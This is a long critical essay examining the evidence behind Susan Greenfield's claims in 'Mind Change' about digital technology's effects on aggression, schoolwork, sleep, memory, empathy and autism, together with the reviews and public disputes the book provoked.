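Researchers have argued about violent games for decades. Craig Anderson and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of about 130,000 people and found a correlation of roughly 0.19 between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour. If people were divided into two equal halves by how much they play violent games, about 56 of every 100 in the heavier-playing half would be more aggressive than the typical person, compared with 44 of every 100 in the lighter half. The difference is real but too small to identify which players are aggressive.

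The editorial cited this meta-analysis for "a small, transient increase" in aggressive thoughts and behaviour, which understates its findings. Anderson's team included studies that followed people over time and concluded that the effect lasts. The editorial was more justified in mentioning doubts about the quality of the evidence. Many of the experiments measured aggression by how loud a blast of noise participants chose to give a fictitious opponent.

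Greenfield replied by citing Tobias Greitemeyer and Dirk Mügge's 2014 meta-analysis of 98 studies, which, she correctly wrote, concluded that violent games increase aggression. She left out its finding that games in which players help one another make people less aggressive and more helpful. The editorial had made a similar point, that cooperative games may encourage helpful behaviour. Greenfield's rejoinder is that most popular games are about a man fighting his way through a hostile world, which, if true, is a complaint about what the industry chooses to sell.

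Later research has mostly found a smaller effect. Anna Prescott and colleagues (2018) pooled 24 longitudinal studies of about 17,000 young people and found that violent gaming predicted later physical aggression, with an effect of about 0.08 after adjusting for other influences. Aaron Drummond and colleagues (2020) pooled 28 samples from such studies and found an effect of about 0.06. Prescott's team presented its result as evidence that the games matter, while Drummond's team presented its result as evidence that they don't. The dispute is now less about the size of the effect than about whether an effect that small deserves attention.

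Andrew Przybylski, who co-wrote the editorial, and Netta Weinstein ran a preregistered study in 2019, fixing their analysis before they saw the data. They surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, asked parents about the teenagers' behaviour, and used official age ratings to judge how violent the games were. They found no link between violent games and aggression. Simone Kühn, whose scans of gamers Greenfield relies on, published an experiment in 2018 in which adults played the violent Grand Theft Auto V, the peaceful Sims 3 or nothing for two months. The violent game produced no detectable rise in aggression. With only 77 adults, the trial could have missed a small effect, but a large one looks unlikely.

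### A PlayStation and the hours it takes

The clearest test of whether gaming takes time from other activities is an experiment by Robert Weis and Brittany Cerankosky (2010) with 64 boys aged six to nine whose families did not yet own a console. The researchers gave half the boys, chosen at random, a PlayStation at once and promised the rest one after four months. By then, the boys with consoles had spent less time on schoolwork at home and had lower reading and writing scores than the boys still waiting. Their teachers also reported more problems with schoolwork.

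Because the consoles were assigned at random, they very probably caused the difference. It is less certain how they did so, because the researchers did not control how much homework the boys did and could only infer from their use of time that lost study was to blame. That is still the obvious reading, and Bell and colleagues use the experiment to argue that games damage school performance by displacing academic work, without altering the ability to think.

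Greenfield calls the displacement of schoolwork "beyond dispute". She asks why the editorial omits the displacement of real conversation, which would deprive children of practice at getting on with people. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Scientific American reports that teenagers who use social media more also spend more time with friends offline, though this might be because sociable teenagers do more of both.

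The evidence on sleep is harder to judge. Przybylski and colleagues describe a review of 87 studies, of which 59 linked more screen use to less sleep, 15 found no link and 13 found that the link depended on circumstances. They suspect that some people turn to screens because they cannot sleep. They also cite a 2011 South Korean law that barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. and added two minutes to their nightly sleep. But the law did not meaningfully reduce children's internet use, so it was a weak test of whether less screen use improves sleep.

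### Search engines and memory

Greenfield thinks that heavy reliance on search engines could leave people mentally quick but short of deep understanding. The best-known experiments on the subject are by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, who published four of them in *Science* in 2011:

1. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions, then named the colour of words on a screen as fast as they could while holding a six-digit number in mind. After hard questions they took 712 milliseconds over computer-related words and 591 over other words. The researchers reasoned that a student stuck for an answer thinks of looking it up, so a word such as "Google" becomes more distracting.
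2. Sixty people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, including one that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save the statements and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected erasure later recalled about 30 per cent, and the others about 20 per cent. Telling people to remember the statements made no detectable difference.
3. After typing each statement, people saw a message that the computer had erased it or saved it, sometimes in a named folder. They later recognised 93 per cent of the erased statements and 85 to 88 per cent of the saved ones. But they were better at remembering that a statement had been saved than that one had been erased.
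4. People typed statements that the computer filed in folders with dull names such as "Facts". They recalled the right folder for 49 per cent of the statements but only 23 per cent of the statements themselves. The comparison favours the folders, because the researchers gave a hint from the statement when they asked about its folder, and there were only a few names to remember.

Sparrow's team concluded that the computer had become part of people's transactive memory, which means remembering who or what holds a piece of information instead of the information itself. Couples do this when one remembers the birthdays and the other the bills. Bell and colleagues note in their editorial that people who work in teams do it too, and call it adaptive. Greenfield answered that there was nothing to dispute, since they agreed that technology affects memory, but they differ over whether to regret it.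 Wegner was less relaxed about it than Bell and colleagues. He and Adrian Ward wrote in *The Internet Has Become the External Hard Drive for Our Memories*, in Scientific American, that the internet may be replacing some of people's own mental faculties as well as the friends they used to ask.

Other researchers have had mixed success repeating the experiments. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the colour-naming task in 2018 and found no significant effect. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, their result leaned in the original direction but was well within what chance could produce. Sparrow objected that they had shown words more than once and used outdated ones, since she had run her own version in 2006, when people still searched with AltaVista. Guido Hesselmann then met most of her objections in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a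 “Google Stroop effect”* (2020), using newer words such as "WhatsApp" and showing each only once. His data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. He also noticed that the original paper used only four of the words in its main comparison and did not explain why.

The finding about saved and erased statements has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it, but only when a practice round had shown people that the computer saved reliably. This makes sense, since people are unlikely to rely on storage they don't trust. The need for a practice round is slightly awkward, though, because Sparrow's team had found the effect without one, as McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* points out.

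Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 22 articles and reported a moderate effect overall. The pooled figure is not much use because individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations and the articles covered topics as different as physics lessons on tablets and memory training for older people.

If people share the work of remembering with their devices, they should gain something in return, such as a better memory for where things are or more attention for the next task. Some earlier experiments found such gains. For example, saving one file helped people learn the contents of the next. Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026), in *Digital amnesia*, looked for these gains in seven preregistered experiments with 892 students, who took screenshots of some works of art and only looked at others. The students remembered the screenshotted works markedly worse,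 and the researchers found no consistent compensating benefit. Taking a screenshot of a painting differs from searching the web, but the result is a reason not to assume that every such loss is offset by a gain elsewhere.

### Information and knowledge

Greenfield's deeper complaint is that quick searching supplies information but discourages the time and effort that knowledge takes. Information consists of separate facts, while knowledge, as she uses the word, means connecting facts so that each makes sense in light of the others. Benjamin Storm, one of the researchers who repeated the saving experiment, raised a similar worry. He told UC Santa Cruz (2018) that people who habitually use Google retrieve less from their own memories, and so miss the chance to build "deeper, higher-level learning structures".

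None of Sparrow's experiments tests Greenfield's claim. Her participants did not search the internet, and the material was unrelated trivia, such as the size of an ostrich's eye, which someone could forget without understanding a subject any less well. To test the claim, researchers would have to teach people a subject with and without a search engine, then ask them to explain it or apply it to a new problem.

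Two later lines of work come closer to Greenfield's worry. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, gave people a list of words from eight categories, such as kinds of fruit, and let them save it. Some expected to have the list during the memory test, and others knew they would not. Those who expected to have it remembered both the words and the relations between them less well. This is the closest match to Greenfield's worry, though recognising that two words belong to the same category is a very modest kind of knowledge. Matthew Fisher and colleagues (2015) found that people who had just looked up explanations online rated their own understanding of unrelated subjects more highly. The study measured confidence and left open whether the searchers understood any less.

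The book's evidence on reading is also unclear. Davies noticed that Greenfield reports that people understand paper books better than e-books, then a few pages later describes a study that found no difference, without trying to reconcile the two findings.

### What each kind of study can show

Repeated surveys showed empathy falling and then recovering, but they cannot link either change to individuals' habits. Longitudinal studies can follow the same children through the years that concern Greenfield most, though other differences between families may still explain the results. Experiments largely rule out that explanation, but researchers can test only changes they can make themselves, such as giving people a console for four months or taking away Facebook for six weeks.

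Researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up without the internet, but Facebook's arrival at American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006 partly substituted for such an experiment. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared students' answers to health surveys before and after Facebook reached their college, using colleges that did not yet have it as a comparison group, and found that mental health got slightly worse. Their study gives better grounds for concern about social networking than the falling empathy scores did, but it measured students' own distress, not their empathy for others.

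## The critics and Greenfield's defence

### The reviews

Most reviewers of *Mind Change* agreed that the effects of digital technology deserve study, but disagreed about whether Greenfield had weighed the existing studies properly.

Of the reviewers, Leyla Sanai liked the book most. In *Mind Change by Susan Greenfield, book review* (2014), for the *Independent*, she called it fascinating and its author lucid and thorough. She had only minor complaints. She thought Greenfield should have covered pornography, and she corrected an oversimplified remark about oxygen and exercise. But she left out Greenfield's caution when summarising the book, stating as settled fact that video games cause surges of dopamine "similar to that seen in drug abuse". Greenfield's literary agency quotes more praise, including the *Mail on Sunday*'s description of her as "a thoughtful, responsible scientist", but agencies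 choose such lines to sell books, so they are a poor guide to the full reviews.

Two academics took positions between Greenfield and her critics. The psychologist Nick Haslam, in *Digital wildfire*, his review for *Australian Book Review*, read the book as a humanist's defence of depth, privacy and conversation. He called its synthesis of the research "tendentious and incomplete", but he thought that academics were often just as one-sided in celebrating digital technology, and that it was too easy to dismiss Greenfield as nostalgic. Davies found the *BMJ* editorial by Bell, Bishop and Przybylski "overly harsh" by the standards applied to other popular books by scientists, such as Steven Pinker's. His comparison is fair to Greenfield as an author, but it is less useful to parents who read her for advice, because they need to know how good the evidence is.

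Brabazon was hostile to the book, objecting that Greenfield has no expertise in digital culture, ignores the disciplines that study it and relies heavily on journalism. According to the preface, Greenfield already had a first draft when she recruited Olivia Metcalf, who had just finished a PhD on video games, to help. Brabazon inferred from this that the draft was opinion and that Metcalf supplied the references. Greenfield wrote only that Metcalf helped make sure the manuscript covered the wide range of research.

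The most common complaint was that Greenfield gives strong and weak evidence much the same weight. Price said she does this with anecdotes, single papers and meta-analyses, and Suida said she does it with company surveys and peer-reviewed studies. Vaughan Bell, later the first author of the *BMJ* editorial, made the same complaint about her use of companies' marketing surveys, in a passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *A review of Susan Greenfield's "Mind Change"* (2014). For example, another reviewer in the *Independent* was startled to learn from Greenfield that Facebook had played a part in 33 per cent of marriage breakups in 2011. The figure came from Divorce Online, a firm that sells divorce services and had counted mentions of Facebook in a sample of petitions. A petition might mention Facebook only because a wife discovered an affair through a message there, which doesn't mean that Facebook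 caused the breakup.

In *Head in the Cloud*, his full review for *Literary Review*, Bell credited Greenfield with at least trying to discuss the published studies that bear on her concerns. But he thought she was making a public health argument without the tools for it. Someone with those tools would estimate how many children use screens heavily and how much that use raises their risk of a specific harm.

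In *Mind Change: Susan Greenfield has a big idea, but what is it?* (2014), the *Guardian* blogger Martin Robbins accused Greenfield of misreporting research. One of his examples was her account of an American survey in which young gamers spent 30 per cent less time reading and 34 per cent less time on homework. Greenfield suggested that children who do badly at school may play more. Robbins called this fiction because the survey did not measure school performance, but she had introduced it with "perhaps", as one possible explanation. His objection to her statement that literacy was declining was stronger. He and Suida both pointed out that it was rising.

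### The claim about autism

Greenfield had linked screens to autism well before she wrote the book. In her 2009 Lords speech she wondered whether "screen relationships" had contributed to the rise in diagnoses. Two years later *New Scientist* asked her for evidence that digital technology affects the brain, and her answer included the increase in autistic spectrum disorders. *Susan Greenfield Causes Autism* (Neuroskeptic, 2011) quoted her defence: "I point to the increase in autism and I point to internet use." She added that it is very hard to establish a cause.

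Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who studies developmental disorders, replied in an open letter, which Robbins quotes at length. She wrote that the internet came too late to be the cause of autism, because diagnoses were rising well before most people were online, and autistic children usually show signs by the age of two, long before they use Facebook or Twitter. Most researchers attributed most or all of the rise to changes in diagnostic criteria. Bishop also reminded Greenfield that people had already told parents to blame autism on their own coldness, vaccines and dental fillings, and asked her to stop talking about it.

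Greenfield is more careful about autism in the book. In the extract printed with the *Observer* interview, she writes mostly of "autistic-like" difficulties and concedes that nobody can draw firm conclusions. But she writes that early and prolonged exposure to screens "cannot be dismissed out of hand" as a trigger for autism itself. The supporting papers are weak evidence, for different reasons. Bishop went through them one by one in a blog post of 26 September 2014, *Why most scientists don't take Susan Greenfield seriously*.

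On *Hard Talk*, Greenfield made a stronger claim about the brain-wave study than she does in the book. She said that people with autistic spectrum disorder respond about as strongly to a picture of a table as to a face, and that heavy internet users show a similar pattern. The weaker responses she reports in the book do not establish this similarity. Even a matching pattern would not mean that the two groups had the same condition, because different causes can produce the same response.

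The study of television is a 2006 working paper by Michael Waldman, Sean Nicholson and Nodir Adilov, then at Cornell, which had not appeared in a journal. They could not assign toddlers to watch television, so they used rainfall instead. Small children watch more television when it rains, so if television contributes to autism, rainier counties should have more of it. They found this pattern in California, Oregon and Washington. Economists often use this kind of reasoning, but it works only if rain has no other effect on autism. Rain also keeps children out of the sun and exposes them for longer to whatever is in the air at home. Robbins proposed that wealth explained the results, since richer families were more likely both to have cable television and to get a diagnosis. The study was also about television, and Greenfield simply supposes that the internet would have a similar effect.

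Catrin Finkenauer and colleagues (2012) surveyed married couples and found that spouses with more autistic traits were more likely to use the internet compulsively, but did not use it more often. The finding about frequency is a problem for Greenfield, because if time online produced the traits, one would expect people with more of them to spend more time there. The finding about compulsive use may mean only that people with these traits find it hard to stop using the internet. Greenfield herself told the *Observer* that autistic people are more drawn to the cyber world.

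She also cites Irva Hertz-Picciotto and Lora Delwiche, who found that changes in diagnosis did not explain all of the increase in California. But an unexplained increase is not evidence for any particular explanation. Their main comparison followed children born between 1990 and 2001 up to age five, and hardly any of them can have used a social network by then.

### "Autistic-like traits"

Greenfield's main defence is that her critics confuse two claims. When Sackur told her the National Autistic Society had accused her of scaremongering, she answered that she was talking about autistic spectrum disorder, which is "not the same as autism". This distinction is mistaken, because autism spectrum disorder is the current diagnostic term for all forms of autism.

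Her distinction between autism and "autistic-like traits, such as avoiding eye contact" is more sensible. Someone can be poor at reading faces without being autistic, and it is reasonable to ask whether children who get little practice at conversation become worse at it. But that question is about social skills, and the word "autistic" only makes it more alarming. Autism also involves repetitive behaviour, intense interests and unusual responses to sound or touch, none of which Greenfield's argument about practice would explain. She also does not keep to the distinction. Davies notes that she separates autism from autistic-like traits on page 136, then suggests on page 137 that early exposure to screens might explain part of the rise in clinical autism. Davies defends much of the book but thinks she may be "on shaky ground" here.

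In August 2015 Bell and colleagues called the claim "entirely implausible" and potentially stigmatising. Bell then debated Greenfield on *Channel 4 News*. According to his account at Mind Hacks, she argued that most autistic children are not diagnosed until they are five, by which time many have used computers. Bell replied that doctors diagnose autism partly from a child's history, so a child could not become autistic at four or five. He was right that autism does not begin when it is diagnosed.

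Greenfield's written reply, *The Impact of Screen Technologies*, cites six items on the subject. Three are the papers on brain waves, television and married couples. A fourth compares video game use in boys who already had autism and in other boys, so it cannot show that games caused the condition. The other two are a letter to the *BMJ* by a Dr Oestreicher and an article proposing a theory of autism, which Oestreicher wrote with Karen Heffler. Greenfield does not answer the objection about timing.

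### Screens in infancy

The objection about timing is strong against Greenfield's claims about Facebook and video games. It is weaker against her claims about screens in general, because many babies now watch television or tablets in their first year. Price wrote that nobody could do research to support Greenfield's statement about early exposure, but researchers have since studied the question.

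Heffler and colleagues (2020) used data on 2,152 American children. Those who watched television or videos at 12 months had about 4 per cent more autism-like symptoms at the age of two, but were no more likely to meet the threshold for high autism risk. Megumi Kushima and colleagues (2022) found a much larger association in a study of 84,030 Japanese mothers and their children. Boys who watched screens for two to four hours a day at the age of one had about three and a half times the odds of an autism diagnosis at three, compared with boys who watched none. The researchers found no such association in girls. Only about 4 in every 1,000 children in the study had a diagnosis.

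These children were so young that it is still unclear whether the screen use or the autism came first. A baby who takes little interest in people may be easier to settle in front of a screen. Nagahide Takahashi and colleagues (2023) found that toddlers with a higher genetic likelihood of autism tended to get more screen time, and screens cannot have changed the genes they inherited. Yaakov Ophir and colleagues (2023) pooled 46 studies of more than 560,000 people and found that the association between screen use and autism was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

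"Entirely implausible" was therefore perhaps too strong a description of a link with watching television in infancy. But none of this research supports a link with social networking, and Greenfield had no good evidence for one when she proposed it.

### Five hundred papers, and the request for one

Greenfield told Sackur that her website listed "500 peer reviewed papers" in support of possible problems with screens. Bishop checked the list and found 395 items, of which 234 were peer-reviewed papers. Of those, 168 dealt with technology's effects on behaviour and only 15 with its effects on the brain. That is still a lot of papers, but the small number about the brain matters more than the inflated total, because Greenfield warns as a neuroscientist that technology is "rewiring our brains". No total could have settled the question, because someone who collects papers in support of a worry may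 leave out the ones that found no effect.

The argument over peer review began in October 2011, after Greenfield spoke at the opening of a new wing at a boarding school. Reports said she had blamed computer games for dementia in children, and a spokesperson then said she hadn't quite meant that. In *Why won't Professor Susan Greenfield publish this theory in a scientific journal?*, Ben Goldacre (2011), a doctor who wrote *Bad Science*, asked her to set out her claims where specialists could assess them. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2011), he put more weight on the "second stage", when other scientists read the published paper and look for flaws, than on the two or three referees who read it before publication. He also argued that the public may find a technical case appealing without being able to judge it.

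Pete Etchells and Chris Chambers (2014), in *Susan Greenfield: why is she reluctant to engage with 'mind change' critics?*, instead wanted Greenfield to do relevant research herself. She told Sackur that it is "irrelevant who's done it", and that she cannot cover everything from molecular biology to epidemiology. It might be admirable for someone who campaigns on a question to study it, but her answer is a good one, because a sound experiment would be no sounder if she had run it.

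That does not answer Goldacre, since a review paper needs no new experiments. Nor does her other reply, to the *Observer*: "To have the smoking gun, one experiment? Please." She is right that no single experiment could test claims about empathy, attention, aggression and memory, but Etchells and Chambers pointed out that nobody had reasonably asked for one. When a question is too broad for one experiment, scientists write reviews, and Greenfield could have written one for each claim.

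In her reply to the *BMJ*, Greenfield argued that *Mind Change* is "not a specific research paper" but a 100,000-word book for general readers, and that the studies it presents have already passed peer review. This is a fair description of the book, but it does not explain why she has not written a paper as well. Peer review of the individual studies also does not establish that she selected them fairly, described them correctly or drew conclusions that follow from them. Her argument about autism goes wrong on these points, and it relies partly on a working paper that no journal had peer reviewed.

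Peer review does not guarantee truth, and Greenfield told Sackur that cautious committees can stifle new ideas. But she was talking about grants, and a review article needs little funding. Bell notes at Mind Hacks that Greenfield has continued to publish peer-reviewed papers about Alzheimer's disease. Davies thinks reasonable people could disagree about whether scientists should take such claims straight to the public. That seems right for claims about memory or attention, where a misled reader may just use a phone less. It is harder to accept for claims about autism, because parents may blame themselves for their child's condition.

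The quarrel also became personal. Greenfield told the *Observer* that Goldacre had "bottled out" of talking to her three times, and he called this entirely untrue. She told Sackur that Goldacre was a journalist, not a scientist. The two could not agree on the terms of an event at the Royal Society of Arts in October 2014. Goldacre said the society had asked him to chair her lecture and withdrawn the invitation when she objected. The society said she had preferred to debate him under a neutral chair, and he had declined because he was not an expert on her subject.

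### "I've never said 'damage'"

When Andrew Anthony, interviewing Greenfield for the *Observer*, told her that she speaks of modern life doing "damage" to people's brains, she interrupted. "I've never said 'damage'," she said, and someone must have misquoted her. Anthony then quoted a 2008 *Daily Mail* article under her name, which urged readers to "wake up to the damage" that a gadget-filled, drug-enhanced century "is doing to our brains".

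She may have forgotten a six-year-old article. Her answer to Sackur that September is harder to explain. She called "damaging" a strong word and a value judgment, then said in the next sentence that "there is evidence for physical damage to the brain". When Sackur reminded her that she had also called screen-based life a threat, she agreed that on the whole it was, but said that a threat is different from damage. That distinction is fair, since a threat is only a possible harm. But the scans she relies on show differences in brain tissue, and a difference or change in tissue is not necessarily damage.

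### Later interviews

Greenfield was unrepentant when Jane Bainbridge interviewed her in 2016 for the trade magazine *Research Live*, in *Inside a neuroscientist's mind*. She complained that the *BMJ* editorial had appeared without warning and that the press preferred a story about a "blond Baroness in mini-skirt". She had some reason to resent the tone of the coverage. Brabazon's review, for example, opens with jokes about neuroscientists and blondes. But she also said that "no one criticises me to my face", although she had debated Bell on television the year before. She told Bainbridge that critics who say she lacks evidence might as well say that the Pope isn't Catholic, because she cites hundreds of papers. The editorial's complaint was that she had not appraised the evidence fairly, and citing many papers does not answer it.

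Greenfield cited as the "most telling single example" since the book research in which, she said, most people preferred giving themselves electric shocks to being alone with their thoughts. She took this as a sign that younger people need constant outside stimulation. She seems to have meant experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014), in which 18 of 42 people, fewer than half, gave themselves a shock. Wilson's team also tested adults aged up to 77 and found no link between how much people enjoyed thinking and their age or smartphone use.

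Greenfield also predicted that businesses would soon have customers who are clever but emotionally immature, thin-skinned and unable to hold a conversation for long. She cited adults who play *Pokémon Go*, wear onesies and buy colouring books, and said that this was her prediction, not scientific evidence. She was less gloomy about artificial intelligence. She argued that computers are good at processing information, while people have consciousness, insight and imagination, and a lifetime's experience lets them connect facts into understanding. This argument applies the book's distinction between information and knowledge to machines. The distinction may be a reason to value human thought, but it does not show which jobs a computer can do.

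She returned to these themes in the House of Lords in 2019 and on CNN's podcast Chasing Life on 26 September 2025. In the episode, *How To Use Technology and Not Lose Our Minds*, she and the doctor Sanjay Gupta debated whether people lose some brain function when they delegate thinking to their devices. Greenfield also offered three ways to regain "digital independence", the kind of practical advice that Price had found missing from the book.
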